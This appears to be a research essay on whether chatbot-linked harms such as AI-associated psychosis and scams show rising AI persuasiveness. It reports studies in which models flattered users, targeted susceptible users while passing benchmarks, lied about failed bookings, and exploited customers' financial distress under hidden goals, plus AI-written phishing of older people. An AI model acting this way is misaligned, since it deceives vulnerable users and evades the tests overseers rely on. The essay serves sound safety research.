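Sharma and colleagues say they can't identify the cause of the rise. Users may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations. Better models could also have produced a rise by making fewer basic mistakes. If 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations have potential for distortion and 400 are complaints about simple errors, reducing those complaints to 100 would raise the share with potential for distortion from 5% to about 7%. Anthropic also says that its newer models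 are less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, so the trend is poor evidence that Claude itself became more harmful.

### Illness, isolation, sleep and heavy use

**Mental illness.** Most of the people in these records had earlier problems. Of the 60 people in Alexander's survey whose cases were clear enough to classify, 19 already had a psychotic illness and another 19 had a major risk factor, such as using drugs that can cause psychosis. Sixteen had no known risk factors and had only picked up odd ideas. The strict estimate is based on the remaining six.

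If a tenth of the population has a psychotic illness or a major risk factor for one, which is only a guess, these people were about 16 times as likely as others to become a case. That would be far larger than the threefold difference that depression and an unsatisfying social life made in research on scam victims. But the 16-fold figure overstates the chatbots' effect, because these people are more likely to become psychotic even without a chatbot.

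At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 who had used AI in neutral ways. But 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, so most of the first-episode patients had already received psychiatric care. Bergson and colleagues suggest that chatbots may do the most damage early in a psychotic illness. Doctors may also ask more about a patient's recent life during a first episode than during later ones, and so be more likely to record that a chatbot was involved.

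People who expect the harm to spread worry about cases like Torres and Allan Brooks, the Canadian father who thought he had made a world-changing discovery, because neither had a known history of mental illness. *Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review, cautions that such histories often come from the person or the press, and that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused the delusions. Some people probably do come to harm without any history a doctor would have noticed, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

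**Isolation.** Someone who mostly talks to a chatbot has fewer people to tell them that an idea is strange. Alexander compares this to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which a person who sees almost nobody else comes to share the delusions of someone they live with. But among Claude conversations with at least moderate reliance, about a quarter came from people whose human support had collapsed, while most came from people who had some support, but with gaps. Isolation can also be part of the harm, as when Torres cut off his family.

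**Sleep loss.** The 13-year-old girl had not slept for a week when she reached hospital. Long conversations at night can keep people awake, and lack of sleep can trigger mania in people prone to it. A chatbot could therefore contribute to an episode without being especially convincing, as could an urgent work report that kept someone up late. None of the estimates included data on sleep, so how often sleep loss plays a part is unknown.

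**Heavy use.** The published cases typically involve weeks of long conversations. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that dependent use is associated with more symptoms of mental illness. This doesn't show that heavy use causes illness, because the illness can come first, as it did for the 19-year-old, whose heavy use began after his delusions. The girl's messages began three months before she reached hospital, but that doesn't prove they made her ill.

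### Do chatbots make people lonely, or do lonely people use chatbots?

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had nearly 1,000 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end.

People chose how long to talk, so this result doesn't come from random assignment. If a woman's friends had just moved away, that might have made her lonelier and also led her to use ChatGPT more. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to an hour a day and others to five minutes, and make sure they kept to it.

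Sharma and colleagues report that two trials by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no clear long-term benefit to people's well-being from talking with AI. In one trial, people readily followed the AI's personal advice but were no better off for it. The institute also found that people sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less. Together, these findings suggest that chatbots are not a reliable cure for loneliness.

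Loneliness probably leads people to use chatbots heavily, and heavy use probably makes some people lonelier. The evidence for the first claim is common sense and correlation, and the evidence for the second is even weaker. The difference matters when counting harm, because if lonely people simply use chatbots more, a lonelier society would produce more cases of harm even if the chatbots stayed the same.

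### Could flattery mislead a perfect reasoner?

Chandra and colleagues argue that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even people who are neither ill nor irrational. In their mathematical model, the user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she changes her beliefs by exactly the right amount for the evidence she thinks she has received.

In the model, vaccines are safe, but the user starts out undecided about whether they are. In each round she states a view, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one.

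An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports what the user has just said, even if it has to make something up. The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each reply multiplies her odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other:

new odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.4)

She becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood once she has heard 12 more replies for it than against it. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this ever happening is (2/3)^12, or less than 1%. With a chatbot that is always sycophantic, it happened in half of the simulated 100-round conversations. If she voices a few doubts early on, the chatbot agrees, which makes her more likely to voice doubt again. In the other half, the same process made her sure of the truth.

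Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one reply out of ten led to a higher rate than an impartial one. Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped but didn't solve the problem, because it could still choose which truths to mention. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, at least one of the two pieces of evidence will support her 64% of the time, so the chatbot can report supporting evidence that often, whereas an impartial chatbot would report it only 40% of the time.

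Warning the user helped more. A user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and judged from its replies how sycophantic it was, was far less likely to end up deluded. She was still at some risk when up to half of its replies were sycophantic, but above that level the flattery became obvious and she stopped trusting the chatbot. Torres and Brooks both kept using their chatbots after they came to suspect that the chatbots were flattering them.

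The model gives good reason to think that being misled doesn't prove a person was foolish, but it is less useful for explaining why so few people come to harm. The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or doctor, and starts with no opinion. Hardly any real users start out undecided on a question like whether they are a prophet. Someone who is 99.9% sure that they aren't one will nearly always say so, and a sycophantic chatbot will agree with them.

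The first suspicion therefore has to come from something else. In the model it arises by chance, but in real life it might come from the start of an illness, a drug, a sleepless week or an idea in a video. That would fit the medical records, in which few delusions seem to have begun with a chatbot. It would also mean that people are most at risk on questions they haven't settled, and most people have a few, such as whether a partner is faithful or a business idea is any good.

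### Changing a belief or agreeing with one

The psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors describe four roles a chatbot can have in a delusion: catalyst, amplifier, co-author and object (Harvard Gazette, 2026). A catalyst sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person. An amplifier strengthens existing symptoms. If a man already thinks his neighbours are spying on him and the chatbot agrees, it would be an amplifier; if he never suspected them until the chatbot raised it, it would be a catalyst. A co-author develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges. When the chatbot is the object, the delusion is about the chatbot itself.

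Bergson and colleagues classified their 28 patients in this way. The chatbot was an amplifier for 18, an object for six, a catalyst for three and a co-author for none, and one case fitted no category. Torous points out that people have long had delusions that the radio or television was talking to them, so the object cases are almost no evidence of how persuasive chatbots are. The three catalyst cases would be the most informative, but the researchers worked from medical notes, not the conversations, and a doctor can easily miss what a patient privately believed a month earlier.

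Anthropic's study similarly found that when Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, it usually did so by agreeing with them and seldom by making things up. Typically, the user asked for confirmation, got it, and built on it.

Agreement can still be persuasion. If the man is 20% sure of his suspicion about his neighbours and a month of agreement makes him 95% sure, he may confront them with a knife when he would otherwise have closed the curtains. Most of the conversations Anthropic flagged for reality distortion escalated, sometimes by adding beliefs that the user hadn't started with. But strengthening a suspicion is much easier than overturning a firm belief. A fairly weak chatbot with no skill at argument could do it by always agreeing. Amplifier cases are therefore better evidence of a chatbot's tendency to flatter than of its ability to persuade.

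A chatbot can also change what people do without changing their beliefs. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had written or coached, usually to a partner, a former partner or a relative. Many regretted it almost at once, and some wrote, "It wasn't me." Quarrelling with a partner is much more common than believing oneself a prophet, so this kind of harm could reach many more people. But these users had asked Claude for the words, so their regret doesn't show that Claude could have persuaded them to send a message they had already refused to send.

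## Do AI systems, and the people who misuse them, single out susceptible users?

Most people whom chatbots seem to have harmed were already ill or at high risk. This could happen even if chatbots treated everyone alike, because the same flattery harms some people more than others. It could also happen because chatbots treat these people differently, or because criminals use AI to find them.

In simulations, training on user approval has produced models that manipulate the few users who are susceptible to it and treat everyone else properly. There is no good evidence yet that this has happened in a public chatbot. Criminals choose victims who seem susceptible, and they use AI, but so far they seem to use it mostly to do the same work more cheaply.

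### Why approval can reward manipulation

Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. Paid raters or other models usually supply the scores, but users can too, by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. User ratings cost the company nothing and show what customers like.

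A man who is trying to stop drinking may give a thumbs up to a chatbot that tells him one drink won't hurt, but a paid rater reading the same reply probably wouldn't. Users also often describe themselves at length, so training can shape the model's replies to fit them, whereas the model has almost no information about a paid rater.

Suppose that encouraging a bad habit gains g points of approval from a susceptible user and loses l points with anyone else. If a fraction p of the people the model encourages are susceptible, encouragement raises its average score only when

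p > l / (g + l)

This has the same form as Herley's condition for when a scammer should pursue someone. If the gain from encouraging a susceptible user equals the loss from encouraging anyone else, encouraging a group raises the model's score only when more than half of the group is susceptible. When only 2% of users are susceptible and they can't be told apart from the rest, the model scores best by encouraging nobody. But if users' statements about themselves identify a group in which 60% are susceptible, it scores best by encouraging only that group.

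### A simulation in which 2% of users were susceptible

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models wrote the users' backgrounds, played the users and rated the replies.

There were four kinds of conversation. Some users told a therapy-style chatbot about a temptation such as drinking or theft, and some asked whether they should try something harmful. Others asked political questions, or wanted to book a ticket when the booking tool was broken and they couldn't see that. Training then went in rounds:

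1. The model talked to a large number of simulated users, who rated its replies.
2. The researchers picked out the conversations with the best and worst ratings.
3. They adjusted the model so that replies like the best ones became more likely and replies like the worst ones less likely.
4. They repeated this with the adjusted model until the ratings stopped rising.

At first, every simulated user was willing to reward bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging people to drink or steal and telling customers that failed bookings had gone through.

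Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging them to steal, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some had backgrounds that described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The others were independent and preferred good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model encouraged their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the backgrounds didn't call anyone gullible.

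Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language missed the change. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on them as it had before training, probably because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful replies. Susceptible users were not too rare to find, since a random sample of 100 users from this population would have an 87% chance of including at least one.

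The attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training to every round did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the benchmark scores. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings. But in the booking conversations, the model being trained stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking customers out of travelling, which is harder to spot.

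This is an early result, and it involved no real people. It shows that the incentive can be enough to produce targeting, but it can't show how many real users would reward harmful encouragement or how recognizable they would be. The simulated therapy users already wanted to do the harmful thing, so the model only had to agree. Training also made the model much better at getting undecided users to go ahead, but Williams and colleagues call that part of the setup unrealistic.

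### What if the model can't tell who wants approval?

Real users seldom say they want flattery. To study this case, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a chatbot to comfort simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

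Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. That figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of training users who wanted validation. It rose nearly as much for posters who asked the model to be honest as for those who didn't. The model could still tell the two kinds of poster apart as well as before, but it had become more likely to take anyone's side.

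When the researchers revealed each user's goal during training, the model did single out validation-seekers. It sided with them at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and sided with other users who were at fault less often than before.

So the same incentive can lead a model either to target certain users or to flatter everyone, depending on what it can find out about them. If few people wanted flattery, the model would probably flatter everyone else only slightly. Zhang and colleagues tested no share of such users between zero and 12%, but going by their figures, a 2% share would raise the model's tendency to side with everyone else by less than one point.

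Models that other developers have released seem to flatter users in general rather than single out susceptible ones. Of six usable models trained for empathy, five sided more often than the models they were built from with at-fault posters who had asked for honesty. None sided only with people seeking validation. Standard sycophancy tests missed the shift in the models that Zhang and colleagues trained, as they did in the simulation by Williams and colleagues.

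Chatbots that remember past conversations have more information about each user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models a message that called for correction, with or without a profile of the user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. But conversations with a different person also raised the rate, so not all of the increase came from tailoring replies to the user.

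The same study weakens the simple explanation that people generally reward flattery. In three large collections of human ratings, the preferred reply was only slightly more agreeable on average, and often when agreement was correct. The preference was stronger when users of a public chatbot-comparison site made a mistaken claim about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, the more agreeable reply won 23 points more often than it lost. In a dataset from recruited raters in five countries, it lost slightly more often than it won.

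There is also some evidence of how training on real users' reactions can affect a model's behavior. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained models to win "Love" reactions, and the version optimized most strongly for them overused phrases like "bye, sending love!" The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. The habit was harmless, but it shows that a model can learn whatever earns approval.

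### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind involved GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star.

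At about this time, OpenAI engineers made many versions of an update and A/B tested the best few, giving them to some users and comparing the users' responses. Users preferred a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, from the same investigation.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

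OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it also endorsed harmful and delusional statements. The update drew a public backlash, and by Sunday OpenAI's own monitoring had also convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports that Altman admitted GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

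OpenAI says its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The A/B tests measured whether users liked the model, and users did. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the New York Times report, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

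OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. But the version it restored dated from March, the month of the strange emails, and The Decoder says it had sycophancy problems too.

The April model seems to have become more agreeable with nearly everyone, which is why the problem came to light within days. If it had flattered only one user in 1,000, it could have passed the same tests, and most people would have had nothing to complain about. From outside, such a failure would look more like the March emails, a few odd messages from people who were delighted with the product. Claude's users likewise tended to rate risky conversations highly.

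### Chatbots with a hidden sales goal

A business can also give a chatbot a goal that customers never see. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models on 540 invented customer-service scenarios. They found which of two options each model would normally recommend, then told it to promote the other. The customer mentioned a difficulty, such as anxiety or lack of money, in some messages and said the opposite in matching ones.

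In one example, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no hidden goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When it was instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

Fourteen models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. Among the nine open models, which anyone can download, the rate of such exploitation was 10 percentage points higher when customers said money was tight than when they said it was no problem. Anxiety raised the rate by 7 points. Having nobody to talk to made no difference, and customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less often.

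The newest OpenAI model in the test, GPT-6.1-sol, hardly ever promoted the hidden goal. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, promoted it fairly often but was less likely to exploit a customer's finances when money was tight. So companies can probably prevent much of this behaviour. However, the newest Google model exploited both anxiety and money troubles more than the open models did on average.

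These models were following instructions, so the results don't show that they had learned whom to target from users' ratings. Jiang and colleagues also studied only single replies and did not measure whether customers would take the advice.

### Phishing emails to older volunteers

Criminals can deliberately use AI to target susceptible people, even if chatbots don't learn to do so by accident. In Heiding and Lermen (2025), *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, 108 older people from two organisations in California agreed to take part in a study about emails. Each received one to three simulated phishing emails written by AI. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link, which took them to a page explaining the study.

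Carrier Management (2025), reprinting a Reuters investigation done with Heiding, compares that 11% with a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients' employees fell for 5.8% of test emails. But the 11% is a share of people, not emails. The researchers sent 268 emails, so the comparable figure is 4.5%, and with so few clicks the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

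The trial shows that AI-written emails can fool older people. It included no human-written emails and no younger participants, so it doesn't show whether AI-written emails fool more people than other emails do, or whether older people are easier to fool. The volunteers may have been more careful than usual because they knew the study was about emails. On the other hand, the reporters had chosen the nine most promising emails from several dozen.

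One of the 12 was Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked on an offer of discounts for older people. He didn't need a discount and couldn't explain why he had clicked.

### AI and humans as false friends

Romance fraud depends on weeks of conversation, so a single email is a poor test of it. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 people texted two partners for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. They thought both partners were human, but one was an AI. The conversations were platonic, and on the last day each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

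Participants trusted the AI more than their human partner and sent it most of their messages. Ten people (about 46%) installed the app the AI suggested, compared with four (18%) for the human. Because everyone had both partners, at least six people installed the AI's app but not the human's.

This is the most direct evidence that AI could deceive people who would have resisted a human scammer, but it is limited. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice. The two partners recommended different apps, so some people may have preferred one app to the other. Installing an app is also a much smaller decision than handing over savings. Still, most participants had a university degree, and the researchers did not recruit them for being lonely or trusting.

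### Cheaper access or better deception?

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around the Southeast Asian compounds where criminal gangs run romance and investment scams. Many were trafficking victims forced to work there. These workers ask early on about a target's job, family and investments. They drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, and spend their time on those who seem lonely, responsive and trusting.

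All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day. The workers mainly used it to translate messages, improve their wording and draft replies. Nobody described an AI that ran the whole trust-building stage by itself. Among the practical reasons, trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI, and gangs left the final request for money to their most skilled people.

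At present, criminals probably use AI mainly to reach susceptible people more cheaply. For example, AI translation lets a gang approach a lonely person in Italy it previously couldn't talk to. Fluent messages also help deceive more careful readers, by removing mistakes that might have alerted them. The balance between these uses could change as AI gets cheaper, since about 87% of the staff in one operation did the kind of scripted conversation that AI could take over.

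### Consequences for an early warning

Singling out susceptible users could produce a false warning. In the threshold model, if an AI became half a standard deviation more persuasive with everyone, the number of people harmed could rise from 3 to 23 in 100,000.

Now suppose its general persuasiveness stays the same, but it learns to recognise the least resistant 2% of users and puts half a standard deviation more pressure on them alone. The number harmed again rises from 3 to 23, because all of the new victims belong to that 2%. Nothing changes for the other 98%, so average pressure rises by only 0.01 standard deviations, and a test on average users would almost certainly find no difference. Someone who saw only the number of victims would wrongly conclude that everyone was in more danger.

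General flattery, as in the GPT-4o update, is easier to detect than manipulation that targets susceptible users, because it changes what ordinary users see. It could still hurt the most susceptible people first, but the harm would come from a change in the model's propensity to flatter, not in its ability to persuade.

If criminals use AI to contact more people, or stop screening them, the number of victims can also rise without AI becoming more persuasive. To distinguish these explanations, investigators would need to know how many people a gang approached and kept pursuing, as well as how many paid.

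Selective behaviour can also hide a danger. A company could train its chatbot to be especially careful with users who seem distressed, much as GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money. Harm among the most susceptible users would then fall, but the chatbot could still be growing more persuasive with everybody else.

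## Would a rise in harm show that AI has become more persuasive?

A rise in harm would not by itself show that AI has become more persuasive. The number of recorded cases also depends on how many people use chatbots, how much they use them, how many of them are vulnerable, how the chatbots tend to behave, and how hard anyone looks for victims. Any of these can raise the count while persuasive capability stays the same, or keep it low while capability grows.

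### Five factors in every count

Suppose, for simplicity, that only vulnerable users come to harm. Then

noticed cases = users × conversations per user × share of users who are vulnerable × chance of harm per conversation × chance that someone notices

In an invented example, a billion people each have 100 chatbot conversations a year, and 1% of these people are vulnerable. Each conversation with a vulnerable person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of harming them, and 3% of cases become public. Chatbots then harm 10,000 people a year, and the public learns of 300 cases. Doubling any one of these factors raises the number of public cases to 600.

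| Factor | Before | After | What might double it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 billion | 2 billion | The service spreads to new countries |
| Conversations per user | 100 | 200 | The chatbot starts to remember people, who come back more often |
| Share who are vulnerable | 1% | 2% | A companion feature attracts lonely people |
| Chance of harm per conversation | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | The model flatters people more, or persuades them better |
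| Chance that someone notices | 3% | 6% | News stories lead doctors to ask about chatbots |

No single factor has to change much. If all five rise by 15%, the count also doubles.

The chance of harm per conversation depends on both how often a model tries to manipulate users (its propensity) and how often it succeeds (its capability). If one model tries to manipulate one user in 100 and succeeds a tenth of the time, it harms 100 users in 100,000. If another tries with one user in 10,000 and succeeds nine times out of ten, it harms nine in 100,000. The second model looks far safer by this measure, even though it is much better at manipulation.

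The factors can also affect one another. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversations from people who had experienced delusions and graded current models' replies. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the start of the conversation. A memory feature or longer chats could therefore raise the risk from each reply as well as the number of replies.

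Research on cannabis shows how a rising count can mislead. According to *Changes in Incident Schizophrenia Diagnoses Associated With Cannabis Use Disorder*, the share of new schizophrenia cases in Ontario associated with problem cannabis use rose from 1.6% in 2006 to 9.6% in 2022. The drug more than doubled in strength over that time, but the risk for each person with a cannabis problem stayed fairly stable, and the share rose mainly because more people had one.

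### How many users would become psychotic anyway?

If a billion people use chatbots and 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year, 250,000 users will fall ill each year even if chatbots cause none of the cases. Many of them will have talked to a chatbot in the week they fell ill.

Both numbers need adjusting. ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which would raise the 250,000 to 300,000. The rate of new illness depends heavily on the definition, the country and the age group. *Global, regional, and national burden of schizophrenia* gives a worldwide rate of 15.4 per 100,000 for schizophrenia alone. *Prevalence and incidence of treated schizophrenia* found a rate of 41.3 among people under 65 in German insurance claims, even though it counted only those who had also received a prescription for the illness.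 The University of Ottawa's *More Ontarians are being diagnosed with psychosis* gives a rate of 99.7 for a wider group of psychotic disorders among Ontarians aged 14 to 20.

| Rate applied to all users | New cases per 100,000 a year | Expected among 1.2 billion users if chatbots have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia, worldwide, 2021 | 15.4 | 185,000 |
| All psychotic disorders, round figure | 25 | 300,000 |
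| Treated schizophrenia, Germany, 2021 | 41.3 | 496,000 |
| Psychotic disorders at ages 14 to 20, Ontario, 2023 | 99.7 | 1.2 million |

The last figure is much too high for ChatGPT as a whole, because most of its users aren't teenagers. But it is relevant to a chatbot that mainly attracts teenagers, which would have many more coincidental cases per user than one that accountants use at work.

Suppose that one user in 100 talks to ChatGPT for hours a day. At the round figure, about 3,000 of these heavy users would become psychotic each year by coincidence. Chandra and colleagues cite the Human Line Project's total of almost 300 cases, about a tenth as many. Some of those cases involve outlandish beliefs without a diagnosed illness, so the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. Still, a few hundred people who became deluded after heavy chatbot use are not enough to show that chatbots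 cause delusions. Transcripts are better evidence, because they can show a chatbot confirming a delusion, whatever first caused it.

Coincidence can hide real harm as well as imitate it. If chatbots caused psychosis in one extra person per 100,000 each year, the rate would rise from 25 to 26 per 100,000. A country with 10 million users would see about 2,600 new cases instead of 2,500. Chance alone moves a count of that size by about 100 either way, so the extra cases would barely stand out in a single year.

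Existing trends make it harder to tell whether AI has caused a rise in harm. The rate of psychotic disorders among Ontario's 14- to 20-year-olds rose by 60% between 1997 and 2023, or almost 2% a year, and nearly all of that period came before ChatGPT. Over the same years, rates among people aged 21 to 50 fell by between a third and nearly two-thirds, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *The incidence of psychotic disorders has increased in more recent birth cohorts*. A researcher who compared teenagers before and after 2022 could easily blame chatbots for a rise that had already begun, while one who studied 40-year-olds could miss a small effect because rates were already falling.

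### When most alerts are wrong

A company can search its own conversations for signs of harm instead of waiting for hospital statistics. But a search for something rare produces mostly false alarms, even with a very good detector.

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is a true case. The detector catches 90% of true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99.9% of the other conversations (its specificity). Among a million conversations:

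- 100 are true cases, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 999,900 are not, and the detector wrongly flags about 1,000 of them.

Only 90 of the 1,090 alerts, about 8%, are right. OpenAI makes the same comparison with medical tests for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

False positives distort trends even more. If the true rate doubles, the detector flags 180 true cases and the same 1,000 false ones. Total alerts rise by only 8%, from 1,090 to 1,180, so someone watching the total might ignore a doubling of real harm. If specificity falls from 99.9% to 99.8%, perhaps because people have started writing more horror stories with the chatbot, alerts rise by 92% while real harm stays the same.

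Reading a random sample of the alerts would largely correct for false alarms. A reviewer who read 1,000 alerts would find about 83 true cases now, and about 153 if the true rate doubled. Finding the missed cases takes much more reading. The detector misses 10 of the 100 true cases, and those 10 are among nearly a million conversations it didn't flag, so a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 unflagged conversations to find one.

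Reviewers also disagree. Clinicians judging whether ChatGPT's replies to people in distress were good enough agreed 71% to 77% of the time. The model that graded replies for Moore and colleagues matched human judgements 77.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the invented detector. Part of the gap is explained by the test's use of difficult conversations, where right and wrong are harder to tell apart than in a request for a recipe.

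### More cases without more persuasive AI

Press attention and user growth probably explain part of the apparent surge in harm in 2025. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) describes how reports of harm from chatbots rose sharply that summer. ChatGPT grew from 400 million weekly users to 700 million between February and July, according to Search Engine Journal's *What OpenAI research reveals about future of search*. That growth alone should have raised the number of cases by 75% in five months. Relatives and doctors also learned from news stories what to look for, and people who had been puzzled by their own experience learned a name for it.

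*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that doctors at Vanderbilt searched their records because they had noticed more patients with delusions about AI. Doctors who have noticed this pattern are more likely to ask patients about chatbots and write down the answers, so later notes may mention chatbots more often than earlier notes would have for the same patients.

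Chatbots had worsened psychosis in 28 patients, 24 of whom appear in notes from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note that this timing coincides with the model's well-known sycophancy, but say their study can't establish a cause. User growth could also explain the pattern. The records ran from December 2022 to April 2026, and about 57% of that time came after the release, so a constant monthly rate would put about 16 of the 28 cases after it. If chatbots had four times as many users on average in the later period, we would expect about 24.

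A change in who uses a chatbot can matter as much as a change in the number of users. Akbulut and colleagues found differences between countries, so a service that grew mainly in India might see its rate of harm change even if the model stayed the same. A change in users may partly explain the rise in risky conversations with Claude. Sharma and colleagues also point out that different chatbots attract different people, so a comparison of two companies' victims partly reflects differences between their customers.

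A more agreeable model can also harm more people without being any better at changing minds, as the GPT-4o update probably did. Such a rise in harm is still a reason to act, even if AI hasn't become more persuasive.

### Fewer cases while AI grows more persuasive

Safeguards can produce the opposite error, in which harm falls even though AI is no less persuasive. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest changes had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies by 65% in conversations about serious mental health problems, and by about 80% where users seemed emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. These changes taught the model how to respond to people in distress, but did not reduce its ability to persuade a healthy person to sell a house.

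If harm also fell by 65%, the risk from each remaining bad reply could nearly triple before the number of victims returned to its old level. In the threshold model, when AI is harming about 3 people in 100,000, the risk would rise that much if persuasiveness increased by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If persuasiveness grew by one standard deviation a year, the safeguard would shorten the warning time by about three months.

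That is a fairly short delay, but companies keep adding safeguards. OpenAI has since introduced safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise dangers that become clear only over time. In OpenAI's tests, people had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, so most users would probably not notice such a safeguard.

Cases can also become less likely to be noticed. A company might stop publishing its figures, or newspapers might lose interest after many similar stories. If the chance that someone notices a case falls from 3% to 1%, the number of victims could triple and the count would stay at 300.

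### Comparisons that could isolate capability

Researchers can rule out many of these explanations by choosing the right comparison. However, none of the five comparisons below isolates capability by itself, mainly because a new model usually differs from the old one in both capability and propensity.

| Comparison | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The same users before and after a model change | Lasting differences between people | Other changes at the same time, such as press coverage |
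| Staggered release to randomly chosen users | User growth, press coverage, coincidence | A change in propensity |
| Harm at different amounts of use | A coincidence unrelated to use | Illness causing the heavy use |
| Users and matched non-users | Illness that would have occurred anyway, if the matching is good | Unrecorded differences, such as loneliness |
| Fixed test conversations across models | Changes in users, exposure and reporting | A change in how strongly replies affect people |

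Researchers could track harm in the same users over time, an approach already used in medicine. *Prescription psychostimulants, atomoxetine and the risk of psychosis in adults* followed 3,770 Swedes with a history of psychosis who started taking drugs used mainly for attention disorders, and counted their psychotic episodes in the year before and the year after. Because each person is compared with themselves, genes and upbringing can't explain a difference between the two years. Only 753 had an episode in either year, so the other four-fifths contribute nothing to the comparison. For a harm that affects one chatbot user in 10,000, a study of a million users might have a few hundred informative cases at most.

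The timing of when people switch models or stop using chatbots can still distort comparisons between models. Someone whose marriage has just ended may switch to a new companion model and become ill in the same month. Someone the old model badly harmed may have stopped using chatbots, which would make the new one look safer than it is.

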